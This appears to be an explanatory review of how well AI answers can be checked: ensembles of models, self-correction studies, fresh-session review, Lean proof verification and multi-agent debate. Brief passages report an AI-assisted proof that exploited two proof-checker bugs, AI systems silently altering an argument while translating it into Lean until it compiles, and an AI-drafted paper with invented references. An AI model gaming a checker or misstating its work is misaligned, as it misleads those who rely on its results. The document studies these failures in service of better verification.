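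Finding the errors that two models share normally requires an answer key. Without one, researchers can count the cases in which both models accept a claim and its opposite. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that these contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers, depending on the dataset. For probes, the range was 5% to 77%.

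In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. The check therefore finds the fewest errors in models that rarely contradict themselves, whether or not their beliefs are true. It also works only if exactly one claim in each pair is true, and a badly written pair can make two correct models look wrong.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a classifier to pick out false claims that both models had accepted. It worked fairly well on the kind of data it was trained on but much worse on new datasets. It did no better with the internal activity of both models than with that of the better model alone. Probes trained only to recognise true claims found the shared errors more reliably, so making the checker more accurate helped more than adding another one.

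### Why models resemble each other

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, suggests that models converge because companies train them on much of the same public internet, refine them with human feedback that may reward similar answers, and use similar neural networks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that companies sometimes build models on the same base models or train one model on another's output, and that they test them on the same benchmarks. All of these causes are plausible, but nobody has separated their effects.

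Spiro had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, estimate the probability of each event in 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters that other researchers had reported earlier.

The contrast is less striking than it looks, because even unrelated forecasts can have highly correlated errors. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so every forecaster's error on a question includes the same outcome. Suppose half of the events happen, and two people give random forecasts, unrelated to each other or to the events, that average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.86.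 The human figures are comparable only if the earlier researchers defined errors in the same way and used similar questions.

All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared mistake. Averaging their forecasts would leave a bias of about 11 points. Spiro also compared the models' bias across five subject areas with that of human forecasters before ChatGPT came out, and found a correlation of 0.87. This is consistent with the models having picked up human biases from their training text, but five data points can't establish it.

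Errors may also become more correlated as models improve, because models may first stop making scattered mistakes while still failing on questions that are unusually hard or where most of the available text is misleading. For example, two models that are each wrong 30% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.2, are both wrong on 13% of questions. If each improves until it is wrong only 5% of the time, but the correlation rises to 0.6, they are both wrong on 3%. The better pair would make fewer shared mistakes, but comparing the two models would expose a smaller proportion of each model's errors.

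### Models of similar quality

Most of these disappointing votes combined strong models with much weaker ones, and the weaker models can outvote the strong ones. Diversity looks more useful when the models are about equally good. Chen selected six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% on hard multiple-choice questions, and compared votes among three different models with votes among three answers from the best one. The error correlation was 0.42 between models and 0.80 between repeated answers, so three votes from different models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent votes, and three from the same model to about 1.2. The mixed groups were 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average, and were more accurate in all 60 of the ways Chen divided the data. On mathematics problems, where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

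*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) trained a program to combine probability estimates from 15 models. The program tended to give more weight to models whose errors differed from the others' (a rank correlation of 0.48), while a model's own accuracy had almost no relation to its weight. This fits the result that physicians improved groups of language models even though most of the models were individually more accurate than the physicians.

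The broadest comparison, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), used ten benchmarks to compare groups of models selected for diversity with other groups of about the same capability. By majority vote, the diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more correct answers on nine. Most of the differences were small. Wrong answers fell from 9.3 to 7.3 per hundred on graduate-level science questions and from 2.4 to 2.2 per hundred on school mathematics.

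The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test in many subjects, where the diverse groups left 5.5 more questions per hundred unanswered. As a result, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers but also 1.2 fewer correct ones. That would be a poor trade in a quiz, but a good one when choosing a drug dose if a pharmacist can look up the cases on which the models disagree.

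## One model reviewing its own work

Most people who want to check an AI model's answer don't assemble a panel. They ask the same model again, which is cheap and sometimes works. "Self-checking" can mean at least four different procedures, though, and they catch different errors:

| Procedure | Errors it can catch | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Ask several times and take the most common answer | Slips that vary between attempts | Any mistake the model makes more often than it gives the right answer |
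| Ask the model to revise its answer | Slips it can recognise on rereading | Mistakes that still look right to it |
| Show the answer to a fresh session of the same model | Mistakes that looked right only because of the earlier conversation | False beliefs and gaps in knowledge |
| Test the answer against something external | Any mistake that changes the test's result | Mistakes in what the test measures |

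Voting, revising and fresh-session review count as self-correction because none uses outside information. A vote among DeepSeek's three identical answers would have confirmed its mistake about the epinephrine flush. A review by DeepSeek would have helped only if the model could produce the right volume by approaching the question differently. Anyone with the resuscitation guidelines could have found the mistake in a minute.

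### Voting and revising

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested both voting and revising on GSM8K, a set of math word problems for schoolchildren. One version of GPT-3.5 solved 76.7% of the problems in a single attempt. Taking the most common of three answers raised this to 82.5%, and the most common of nine raised it to 88.2%. Voting with nine answers therefore removed about half of the errors. If the nine answers had been independent, voting would have removed many more, raising accuracy to at least 96%.

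In the revision test, a model answered a question, reviewed its answer for errors, and then answered again. GPT-4's accuracy on 200 of the problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 lost only about one point on these problems, but on multiple-choice common-sense questions it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Many of the wrong options sounded relevant, and the request for a review seems to have led the model to pick a different one.

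A little algebra shows why revision can easily do harm. Let a be the model's accuracy before the review, s the chance that the review spoils a correct answer, and c the chance that it corrects a wrong one. Accuracy after the review is

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

Review raises accuracy only if c/s, the share of wrong answers the model corrects divided by the share of right answers it spoils, is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the model's initial accuracy. This threshold rises with initial accuracy. A model that starts at 76% needs a ratio of about 3 to break even, while GPT-4, at 95.5%, needs about 21.

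Earlier studies had reported that revision worked, but some of them used the answer key to decide when to stop. The model then never revised a correct answer, so s was zero and accuracy could not fall. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions from 75.8% to 89.7%. These questions have five options, so guessing up to twice among the remaining options after a wrong answer would have raised it to 87.9%. Other studies had given the model fuller instructions for the review than for the original question. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions into the original question of one writing task, the first draft scored 81.8%, and revising it lowered the score to 75.1%.

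*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, found no study in which a model prompted for feedback on its own answers had used it to correct them successfully on general tasks. Self-correction did work on a few unusually suitable tasks, with reliable external feedback, or after large-scale training.

In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on newer models and reached a more favourable conclusion. One method, in which the model criticises and rewrites its answer, raised average accuracy on competition mathematics from 75.1% to 81.8%, and accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 18.6% to 40.7%. But the starting GPQA score was below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, which suggests a problem with the original instructions or the way the answers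 were read. Revision may have helped mainly by fixing that problem. The mathematics result is harder to dismiss, though each test used only about 100 questions.

Methods that used outside sources gave steadier results. The Reflexion method lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 19 percentage points without external tools and raised it by 3 with them.

### The same mistake under another name

A model may leave a mistake in place because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. To separate these explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted errors in the text given to chat models. This text contains hidden labels that show whether the user or the model wrote each part. Tsui put the same wrong statement, such as "1 + 1 is 3", sometimes under the user's label and sometimes under the model's, and let the model continue. If the model corrected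 the statement under the user's label but not under its own, it must have had the necessary knowledge.

The test covered trivial questions, GSM8K problems with a planted reasoning error, and harder mathematics problems with genuine errors by language models. Tsui calculated a "blind spot" for each model:

1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

For example, a model that reaches the right answer after 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. Two of Anthropic's models from the same period, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

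Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. In one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy after its own errors rose from 4.5% to 79.3%. The word contains no information about the mistake, so the model must already have been able to correct it.

Tsui traced the problem to training data. People usually write and prefer polished answers, and at least half of the examples in ordinary instruction data contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that might signal a correction. Examples written by reasoning models often contained dozens of these words. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 such examples cut its blind spot by 76%. Over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, yet the model became better at correcting mathematical errors, so it had probably learned a habit of correcting errors rather than new facts.

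Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning recovered from 91.6% of errors in GSM8K problems when the errors appeared to be its own and 88.9% when they appeared to be the user's.

A planted error is easier to correct than most natural ones, because a model has no tendency to treat "1 + 1 is 3" as true, even when told that it wrote it. When Tsui presented models' own natural errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. At least that share of the errors occurred because the models failed to use knowledge they had. The rest could reflect missing knowledge or some other failure to use it, and the experiment can't distinguish between these.

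### A fresh session

A model can review its work in a new session, where it sees the finished work but not the conversation that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether this makes the model a better reviewer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten programs, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts, and five errors were inserted into each, 150 in total. For example, one program counted Saturdays as business days, and one script credited OpenAI with a technical standard that Anthropic had created.

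The same model then reviewed each item under four conditions, up to three times each:

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Reported problems that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original instructions | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

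F1 combines the two columns before it and is high only if both are. The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session. Its small lead over a single review in the same session could easily be due to chance. The first version of the paper also reported a significant advantage over the single review, but this came from one of the three runs, and Song withdrew the claim after reanalysing the records. Song also excluded one run of the single review because nobody could confirm that its records were the model's unedited output.

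A difference in language complicates even the clearer result. The items were in Korean, and the model reviewed them in Korean in the original session but in English in the fresh one. Using English may have helped the fresh session's reasoning, or it may have hurt its score, since the scoring program compared the findings with Korean descriptions. These results therefore support only the modest practical conclusion that a new session is probably the better place for a second review, if someone wants one.

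The fresh session missed almost three-quarters of the planted errors, even though the same model had produced them. It found 48% of the factual errors but only 13% of those that would cause trouble in the work's intended setting.

Song's own paper is a more natural example. One AI session drafted it, and a fresh session found 15 errors, including two serious inconsistencies in the numbers. But seven of the paper's 15 references had wrong or invented author names, and the reviewer did not question them, because an invented name looks as plausible to a fresh session as to the one that wrote it. A later session that concentrated on the references caught them. The first published version still credited Tsui with figures that do not appear in Tsui's paper. Song discovered this only by comparing every citation with its source.

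### Do better models make harder errors?

Correcting a mistake can require detecting that something is wrong, locating the faulty step and finding the right answer. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured these abilities separately on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. The three models, which newer ones have long since replaced, first solved the problems and then worked on their own wrong solutions:

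| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Recognised as wrong | 57% | 82% | 10% |
| Corrected when asked to check | 17% | 27% | 29% |
| Corrected after the model guessed the faulty step | 27% | 15% | 13% |
| Corrected within three rounds | 20% | 68% | 61% |

Claude corrected more errors than it detected, which is possible because solving a problem again can give the right answer even if the model never identifies the mistake. Hints that pointed to a suspected faulty step made GPT-3.5 and Claude do worse, perhaps because the hints often pointed to the wrong step. Li writes that these hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from five to eight.

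DeepSeek was the most accurate model but corrected the smallest share of its errors. Li concludes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which come from misunderstanding a problem rather than miscalculating. DeepSeek classified 77% of its own errors as errors of logic or interpretation, while GPT-3.5 classified 38% of its own that way.

The evidence for this claim is weak. DeepSeek corrected five of 30 errors. If it had the same correction rate as the other two models combined, about 28%, it would have had a 12% chance of correcting five or fewer. The models that failed to understand the problems also classified their own errors. Ten wrong answer keys among the 500 could account for a third of DeepSeek's apparent errors but only about 6% of GPT-3.5's.

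Li tested the models only on wrong solutions, so the study doesn't show how many correct solutions they would have changed to wrong ones. A model that labeled every solution wrong would have scored 100% on detection.

The hypothesis is still plausible because it fits the fact that self-consistent errors persist as models grow. Tan and colleagues tested four kinds of detection method on these errors, and all four had clear limitations. Detection improved when a classifier also used the internal activity of a different model.

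### The case that self-correction now works

Huang and colleagues asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the right one in the first place. One reply is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Finding two numbers whose product is 8,633 takes searching, but multiplying 89 by 97 is a quick way to confirm the answer. A model that spends more computation on a second method can therefore catch mistakes in its first attempt without learning new facts.

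Most of the discouraging results also concern models that developers hadn't trained to review their own work. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes such training. A model attempts problems with known solutions, and a program labels each attempt right or wrong. The model then earns rewards for judging its own attempts correctly. The researchers found that this training alone made the model better at solving problems, and combining it with ordinary training on solutions improved the results further.

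Reasoning models now check and revise as they write, which may be why Tie and colleagues found that adding a separate correction step helped them little. The small size of the blind spots in Tsui's experiment is consistent with this. GPT-6 Astra also solved 49 of 50 research problems in theoretical physics, which would be hard to explain if it couldn't notice its own mistakes during long calculations. The old conclusion that language models cannot correct their reasoning no longer holds in general.

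A model can correct a false belief that conflicts with other things it has learned. Suppose a model has learned, incorrectly, that Paxlovid and verapamil do not interact. Paxlovid contains ritonavir, which slows the enzyme that breaks down verapamil. If the model knows this and works through the mechanism, it could still find the danger. If it had also learned the wrong enzyme, its check would agree with its wrong answer.

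A related limitation is that the training labels come from problems with known answers. The transfer from other subjects to mathematics in Tsui's experiment suggests that a model may learn a general habit of checking. But it is hard to measure how well that habit works on problems where nobody can supply reliable labels.

### Proof checkers

Mathematics has an unusually strong external check. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, an author writes a precise statement and a proof of it. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked. This check doesn't depend on how persuasive the argument is or whether a person or an AI model wrote it.

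On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Anthropic's model Claude, and it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean. Even at a rate of one error per million lines, a first draft of that length would contain about 17 errors, and Lean will reject a proof with a single invalid step. No human referee could have read it all. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after confirming four things:

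1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it.

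Mathematicians at two universities published their own checks. Sutherland (2026) at MIT reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein (2026) at Waterloo confirmed this in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. He also ran nanoda, a separately written checker, on all 1,484,729 definitions and results that the proof needed, and found no errors.

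Both mathematicians ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so a system from the same company as the proof's co-author helped verify it. This matters less than it would if Claude had read the proof and given an opinion, because the results came from ordinary programs that many other people could run.

### When two proof checkers fail together

Using several proof checkers is a form of N-version programming, and it has the same weakness: different versions can fail on the same input. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, the famous claim that a simple procedure reduces every positive whole number to 1. The proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel and a week-old version of another checker, nanoda, both accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs.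 The kernel failed to inspect one expression, and nanoda inspected that expression but accepted it because of a different mistake. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had copied that part of the design.

A random proof would rarely trigger two separate bugs, but someone trying to fool both checkers would search for one that does. Kumar believed the timing was coincidental, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug, which its developers had fixed a week before the kernel's bug came to light.

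Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) took the incident as evidence against relying on independent checkers. Its author knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and compared such checkers to a spare car that breaks down along with the first. De Moura, who created Lean, replied that fooling both programs had required two different bugs. An AI system specialised in cybersecurity then found several more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

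Lean's developers responded by adding checkers built in different ways (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of these, con-leche, comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof, supervised by Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean. Because a bug in Lean's compiler could still undermine con-leche, Breitner used AI to translate it into the programming language Rust and then proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. An error would now have to get past versions built with two different compilers.

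In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. But AI models had become good at finding such bugs, which made trusting a single checker more dangerous.

### What the formal statement says

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, and it withdrew three the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A single false belief can similarly affect everything an integrator builds on it.

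According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), none of the three came with Lean code, whereas about 45% of the manuscripts did. Because there was only one underlying error, we can't conclude much from this about how often Lean prevents mistakes. Lean would have caught the wrong sign if somebody had formalised the faulty argument.

A proof can pass checking and still prove the wrong statement. Xena gives the example of a short Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b and c and any n of at least 3. The statement is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof. If an author instead wrote a statement that was too weak, they might get a valid proof of a trivial result.

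The Lean code for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with it didn't state the paper's main result at all. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code proved the main results, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might assume it did.

Checking a theorem's formal statement is easy when it uses familiar concepts and hard when it needs many new definitions. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills thousands of pages, relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is that the company Axiom's system proved it, since most mistakes would have made it false.

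A correct formal proof also doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the equations of fluid flow can blow up, and found that the Lean version did not correspond to the written one. An AI system that translates a flawed argument into Lean may repair or replace it without saying so until the code compiles. If the formal statement is right, the difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it does matter to anyone who wants to learn from the written argument or use one of its steps elsewhere.

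They also prove that no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every possible mathematical text. This doesn't rule out reliable translation of ordinary papers.

### Questions that no proof can settle

Few high-stakes questions have a check as strong as Lean. Code comes closest because it can be tested, but faulty programs can pass their tests, as some did in the 1986 experiment and its repeat. A scientific measurement can expose a false prediction if somebody has the time and equipment to make it. Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, but only after people have had to act on them.

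Other questions have no test that could settle them. A doctor who chooses one treatment never sees how the same patient would have done on another. Analysts in 2002 could compare the aluminium tubes with Iraq's rockets, but no single test could show that a whole country had no hidden weapons. The safety of a new reactor design depends on failures too rare to observe, and a contested legal doctrine may have no correct interpretation that a test could reveal.

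People can still check parts of these problems. A pharmacist can look up an interaction and confirm a dose with a calculator, and a reader can open a cited paper to see whether the figures are there. A formal proof could show that a dosing program always follows its rules, but not that the rules are right. Ariane 5's navigation software followed its specification when it shut down after an error, and the rocket was lost.

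## When the checkers talk before they answer

When no test can settle a question, people usually discuss it. Discussion can spread one doctor's warning about Paxlovid and verapamil, but it can also spread mistakes, and then agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The value of a discussion depends largely on whether people exchange reasons or only opinions, and whether others can check those reasons.

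### Seeing other people's estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students worked in groups of twelve, sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times. Between estimates, they were shown nothing about the others' answers for two of the questions, the group's average for two, and everyone's answers for the other two. They earned more money for better estimates and nothing for agreeing with the group.

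Seeing other people's answers made the students more confident and brought their estimates much closer together, but it did not make the groups significantly more accurate.

The psychologist Simon Farrell replied that the individual students had improved. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues agreed in *Reply to Farrell* (2011) and pointed out that the improvement was inevitable. Krogh and Vedelsby's rule for averages implies that if the group's error stays the same while the spread shrinks, the members' average error must shrink too.

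Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 80, 110 and 140. After seeing each other's guesses, they settle on 105, 110 and 115. The average squared error falls from 700 to 117, so someone who asks one of them will probably get a better answer than before. But the group's average is still 110, and the range of guesses no longer includes the true value. An outsider who saw only the second set of guesses would reasonably but wrongly feel confident in them.

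Other researchers doubted that this result was typical. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites earlier work in which feedback improved people's estimates, whether it consisted of statistics or arguments. The paper describes a procedure usually called the Delphi method, in which people answer a private questionnaire, receive a summary of the group's answers or reasons, and then answer again. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* also finds the earlier evidence mixed and attributes part of the difference to people's initial estimates.

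The Zurich data show that the effect of feedback can depend on people's first guesses. A few students made enormous guesses, so the ordinary average of the first estimates was too high on all six questions, although a typical student guessed too low. For Switzerland's population density, the average was 2,644 people per square kilometre, the median was 130 and the true value was 184. Students with low guesses therefore got closer to the truth by moving a little towards the average, and the groups that saw averages improved slightly. If most students had started too high, the same feedback would have made their estimates worse.

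### What only one member knows

The students in Zurich exchanged numbers without reasons. Discussion is more useful when people know different things. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three jurors all know the same two facts that suggest guilt, and each also knows a different fact that suggests innocence. Each juror sees two facts against one, so a vote would convict unanimously, and weighting the votes by confidence wouldn't help. If the jurors told each other everything, they would count three facts for innocence and two for guilt.

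*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) tested whether group members tell each other everything they know. Groups of four students had to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. When every student read all of these points, 83% of 18 groups chose A.

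In another 21 groups, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of its good ones, and all four of B's good points but only one of its bad ones. Together, the four students in each group had all the information, and the instructions warned them that their colleagues might know things they didn't. Only 24% of these groups chose A. Discussion raised the share of students who preferred B from 61% to 75%. In a third version, which split the early support between B and C, 12% of the 17 groups chose A.

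Across all three versions, 52 of the 56 groups chose a candidate who had at least as many supporters as any other before the discussion began. A vote without any discussion would have produced almost the same decisions.

Stasser and Titus explain this partly by how often facts come up. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. People also tend to mention facts that support the candidate they already prefer. After the discussions, students in the groups with divided information remembered more good points about the winner, most of which they had all known from the start.

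The effect is well established. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a review of 65 such studies, in which groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when members had different information than when everyone had all of it. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found a similar bias in groups of three that had to work out which of two professors was up for a teaching award. The groups talked more about what everyone knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed facts known to just one member.

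Stasser and Titus studied questions of judgement, which have no provable answer. According to *Shared Information Bias*, a textbook chapter, the bias is strongest on such questions because the group seeks agreement rather than a correct solution. On a mathematics problem, a member who has the answer can show the others why it is right.

### Finding an expert and following one

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) studied whether teams of four language models make good use of their best member. Each model first answered alone and then told the others its answer. After four rounds of discussion, each gave a final answer, and the majority answer became the team's answer.

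In one task, the team imagined a crash on the moon and ranked 15 items by how useful they would be for survival. In some teams, only one model received information from NASA's expert ranking. The researchers measured a team's error by adding up how many places each item was from its correct position. They used similar tasks about a yacht fire and a student election:

| Who ranked the items | Moon | Yacht fire | Election |
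|---|---|---|---|
| One expert alone | 15.0 | 21.4 | 2.6 |
| Four experts together | 16.2 | 19.1 | 1.8 |
| One expert and three others | 25.1 | 31.8 | 6.1 |
| The same, told who the expert was | 25.4 | 30.6 | 4.6 |

Discussion did no harm when all four models were experts. The loss came from mixing one expert with three non-experts, and Pappu and colleagues divide it into two parts. The difference between the last two rows is the loss from not finding the expert, and the difference between the last row and the first is the loss from not following an expert the team has already found. On the moon task, telling the team who the expert was made no difference, so nearly all of the loss came from not following the expert. On the election task, telling the team removed a little under half of the loss.

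The informed teams were instructed to adopt the expert's ranking and change it only for a clear reason, but the models compromised anyway. In one conversation, the expert explained why a heating unit was of little use on the sunlit side of the moon, and another model proposed moving it up to eighth place as a compromise. On the moon and election tasks, teams that compromised more made larger errors. Larger teams also did worse compared with their expert. Compromising did protect teams against a member instructed to sabotage the ranking, because it diluted that member's bad advice.

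A ranking makes it easy to meet halfway, but a multiple-choice question has no answer between two options. The second part of the study used 100 questions from each of five tests, most of them with newer models:

| Correct answers | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without discussion | 83% | 73% | 44% | 14% | 61% |
| Discussion | 86% | 76% | 51% | 28% | 63% |
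| Discussion, told who the expert was | 86% | 83% | 60% | 36% | 75% |
| Best single model | 86.5% | 78% | 52% | 29% | 73.5% |
| At least one model right | 91.8% | 88.8% | 62.3% | 47.5% | 79% |

The paper's table reports losses of 6.3% to 41.1% for teams that did not know who the expert was, so it doesn't support the abstract's claim that teams lost up to 41.1% even when they knew. These losses are measured against the table's bottom row, a perfect selector that finds a right answer whenever any member has one. Compared with the best single model, the uninformed teams were about equally good on four tests and 10.5 points worse on MATH-500, while the informed teams were better on four of the five.

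This makes discussion look better than the paper's title suggests, but the informed teams had help that no real team would get. The researchers used the answer key to name an expert for each question, choosing a model that had answered correctly if there was one. A team that always followed this advice would have matched the bottom row. The informed teams fell 4% to 24% short of that row, which is a fairer measure of how much they lost by not always following the advice.

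Discussion also beat the silent vote on every test. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 was right 29% of the time, and none of its three teammates was right more than 15% of the time. The teammates could outvote GPT-5 in a silent vote, but discussion gave it a chance to change their answers.

Pappu and colleagues conclude that human teams, unlike AI teams, perform as well as their experts once they know who the experts are. They tested no people themselves and relied on earlier studies, some from the 1980s. Other research is less favorable to human teams. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes experiments in which pairs of people made joint decisions about what they had seen. Pairs who were about equally good at the visual task benefited from working together, while unequal pairs did worse than their better member. The models in Pappu and colleagues'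 ranking tasks, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, are also small and now old.

### Copies of one model in debate

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) examined teams without an expert. Ten copies of a small model answered a question and then revised their answers twice. In the debate, each copy read the other nine copies' answers and shortened reasoning before revising. In the comparison, each copy saw only its own previous answer. Both ended with a vote.

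| Model and subject | One answer, no revision | Revising alone | Debate | Right answers that turned wrong in debate | Wrong answers that turned right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 25.6% | 61.0% | 58.8% | 6.9% | 18.8% |
| Ministral, mathematics | 24.7% | 48.3% | 20.7% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Llama, mathematics | 19.7% | 41.0% | 39.3% | 10.9% | 8.0% |
| Qwen, college subjects | 57.3% | 66.7% | 60.7% | 12.9% | 18.9% |
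| Ministral, college subjects | 53.7% | 65.3% | 62.0% | 14.8% | 17.7% |
| Llama, college subjects | 46.0% | 47.7% | 45.0% | 21.4% | 15.8% |

Debate beat a single unrevised answer in four of the six cases, but revising alone beat debate in all six, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used two to three times as much text.

The last two columns can give too favourable an impression. On the college subjects, Qwen's wrong answers turned right more often than its right ones turned wrong. But Qwen started with more right answers than wrong ones, so one round at those rates would raise its accuracy only from 57% to 58%. After debating, 90% of the Qwen copies agreed, compared with 82% after revising alone. The debating group was less accurate, so its higher agreement would have misled anyone who took agreement as a sign of accuracy.

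Ministral's collapse in mathematics had a different cause. Its copies agreed less after debating, so they weren't simply switching to the majority answer. The long prompts seem to have confused them. Each copy also received only about a hundred words of another's reasoning, which may have been too little to check a calculation. Larger models given each other's complete arguments might do better.

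Using different models doesn't reliably solve the problem. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared debates among different models with debates among copies of one model, using three debate methods on both text and images. The mixed teams beat the best team of copies in one of the six comparisons, tied in one and lost in four. But they beat the worst team of copies every time, so mixing is useful for someone who doesn't know which model is best.

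Li and colleagues also read 100 debates that had ended in a wrong answer. In 65, the models had reinforced each other's false assumptions. In 17, a model had given the right answer but the final step missed it. Forcing one side to play devil's advocate did not help. With Llama 3.1, a method that does this scored 38% on text questions, compared with 51% for a single answer. A model that argues against whatever the others say gives them no information about whether they are right.

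### The best case for debate

A debate produces many answers, so researchers should compare it with a vote among the same number of answers. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) made this comparison with 23 open-weight models in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. On average, three copies of a model that debated for three rounds were right 84.4% of the time, compared with 84.8% for a vote among nine separate answers and 80.4% for a single answer. When three different models debated, they scored about one percentage point lower than a vote among nine answers from the same three models.

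Yet the debates did correct mistakes. Helpful changes of answer were nearly twice as common as harmful ones. Mixed teams overturned 64% of the wrong majorities they started with, compared with 43% for teams of copies. Almost all of the improvement came from the first exchange of answers, and further rounds added nothing. Some earlier results may also have understated how well debate works. Ferreira and colleagues found that long transcripts had left some models no room to answer, and correcting this removed a deficit of 1.8 points.

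Debate has sometimes clearly outperformed voting. In Li and colleagues' tests, one model solved 43% of a set of visual puzzles by voting among five answers and 54% by debating. For the other models, debate had little or no advantage over voting.

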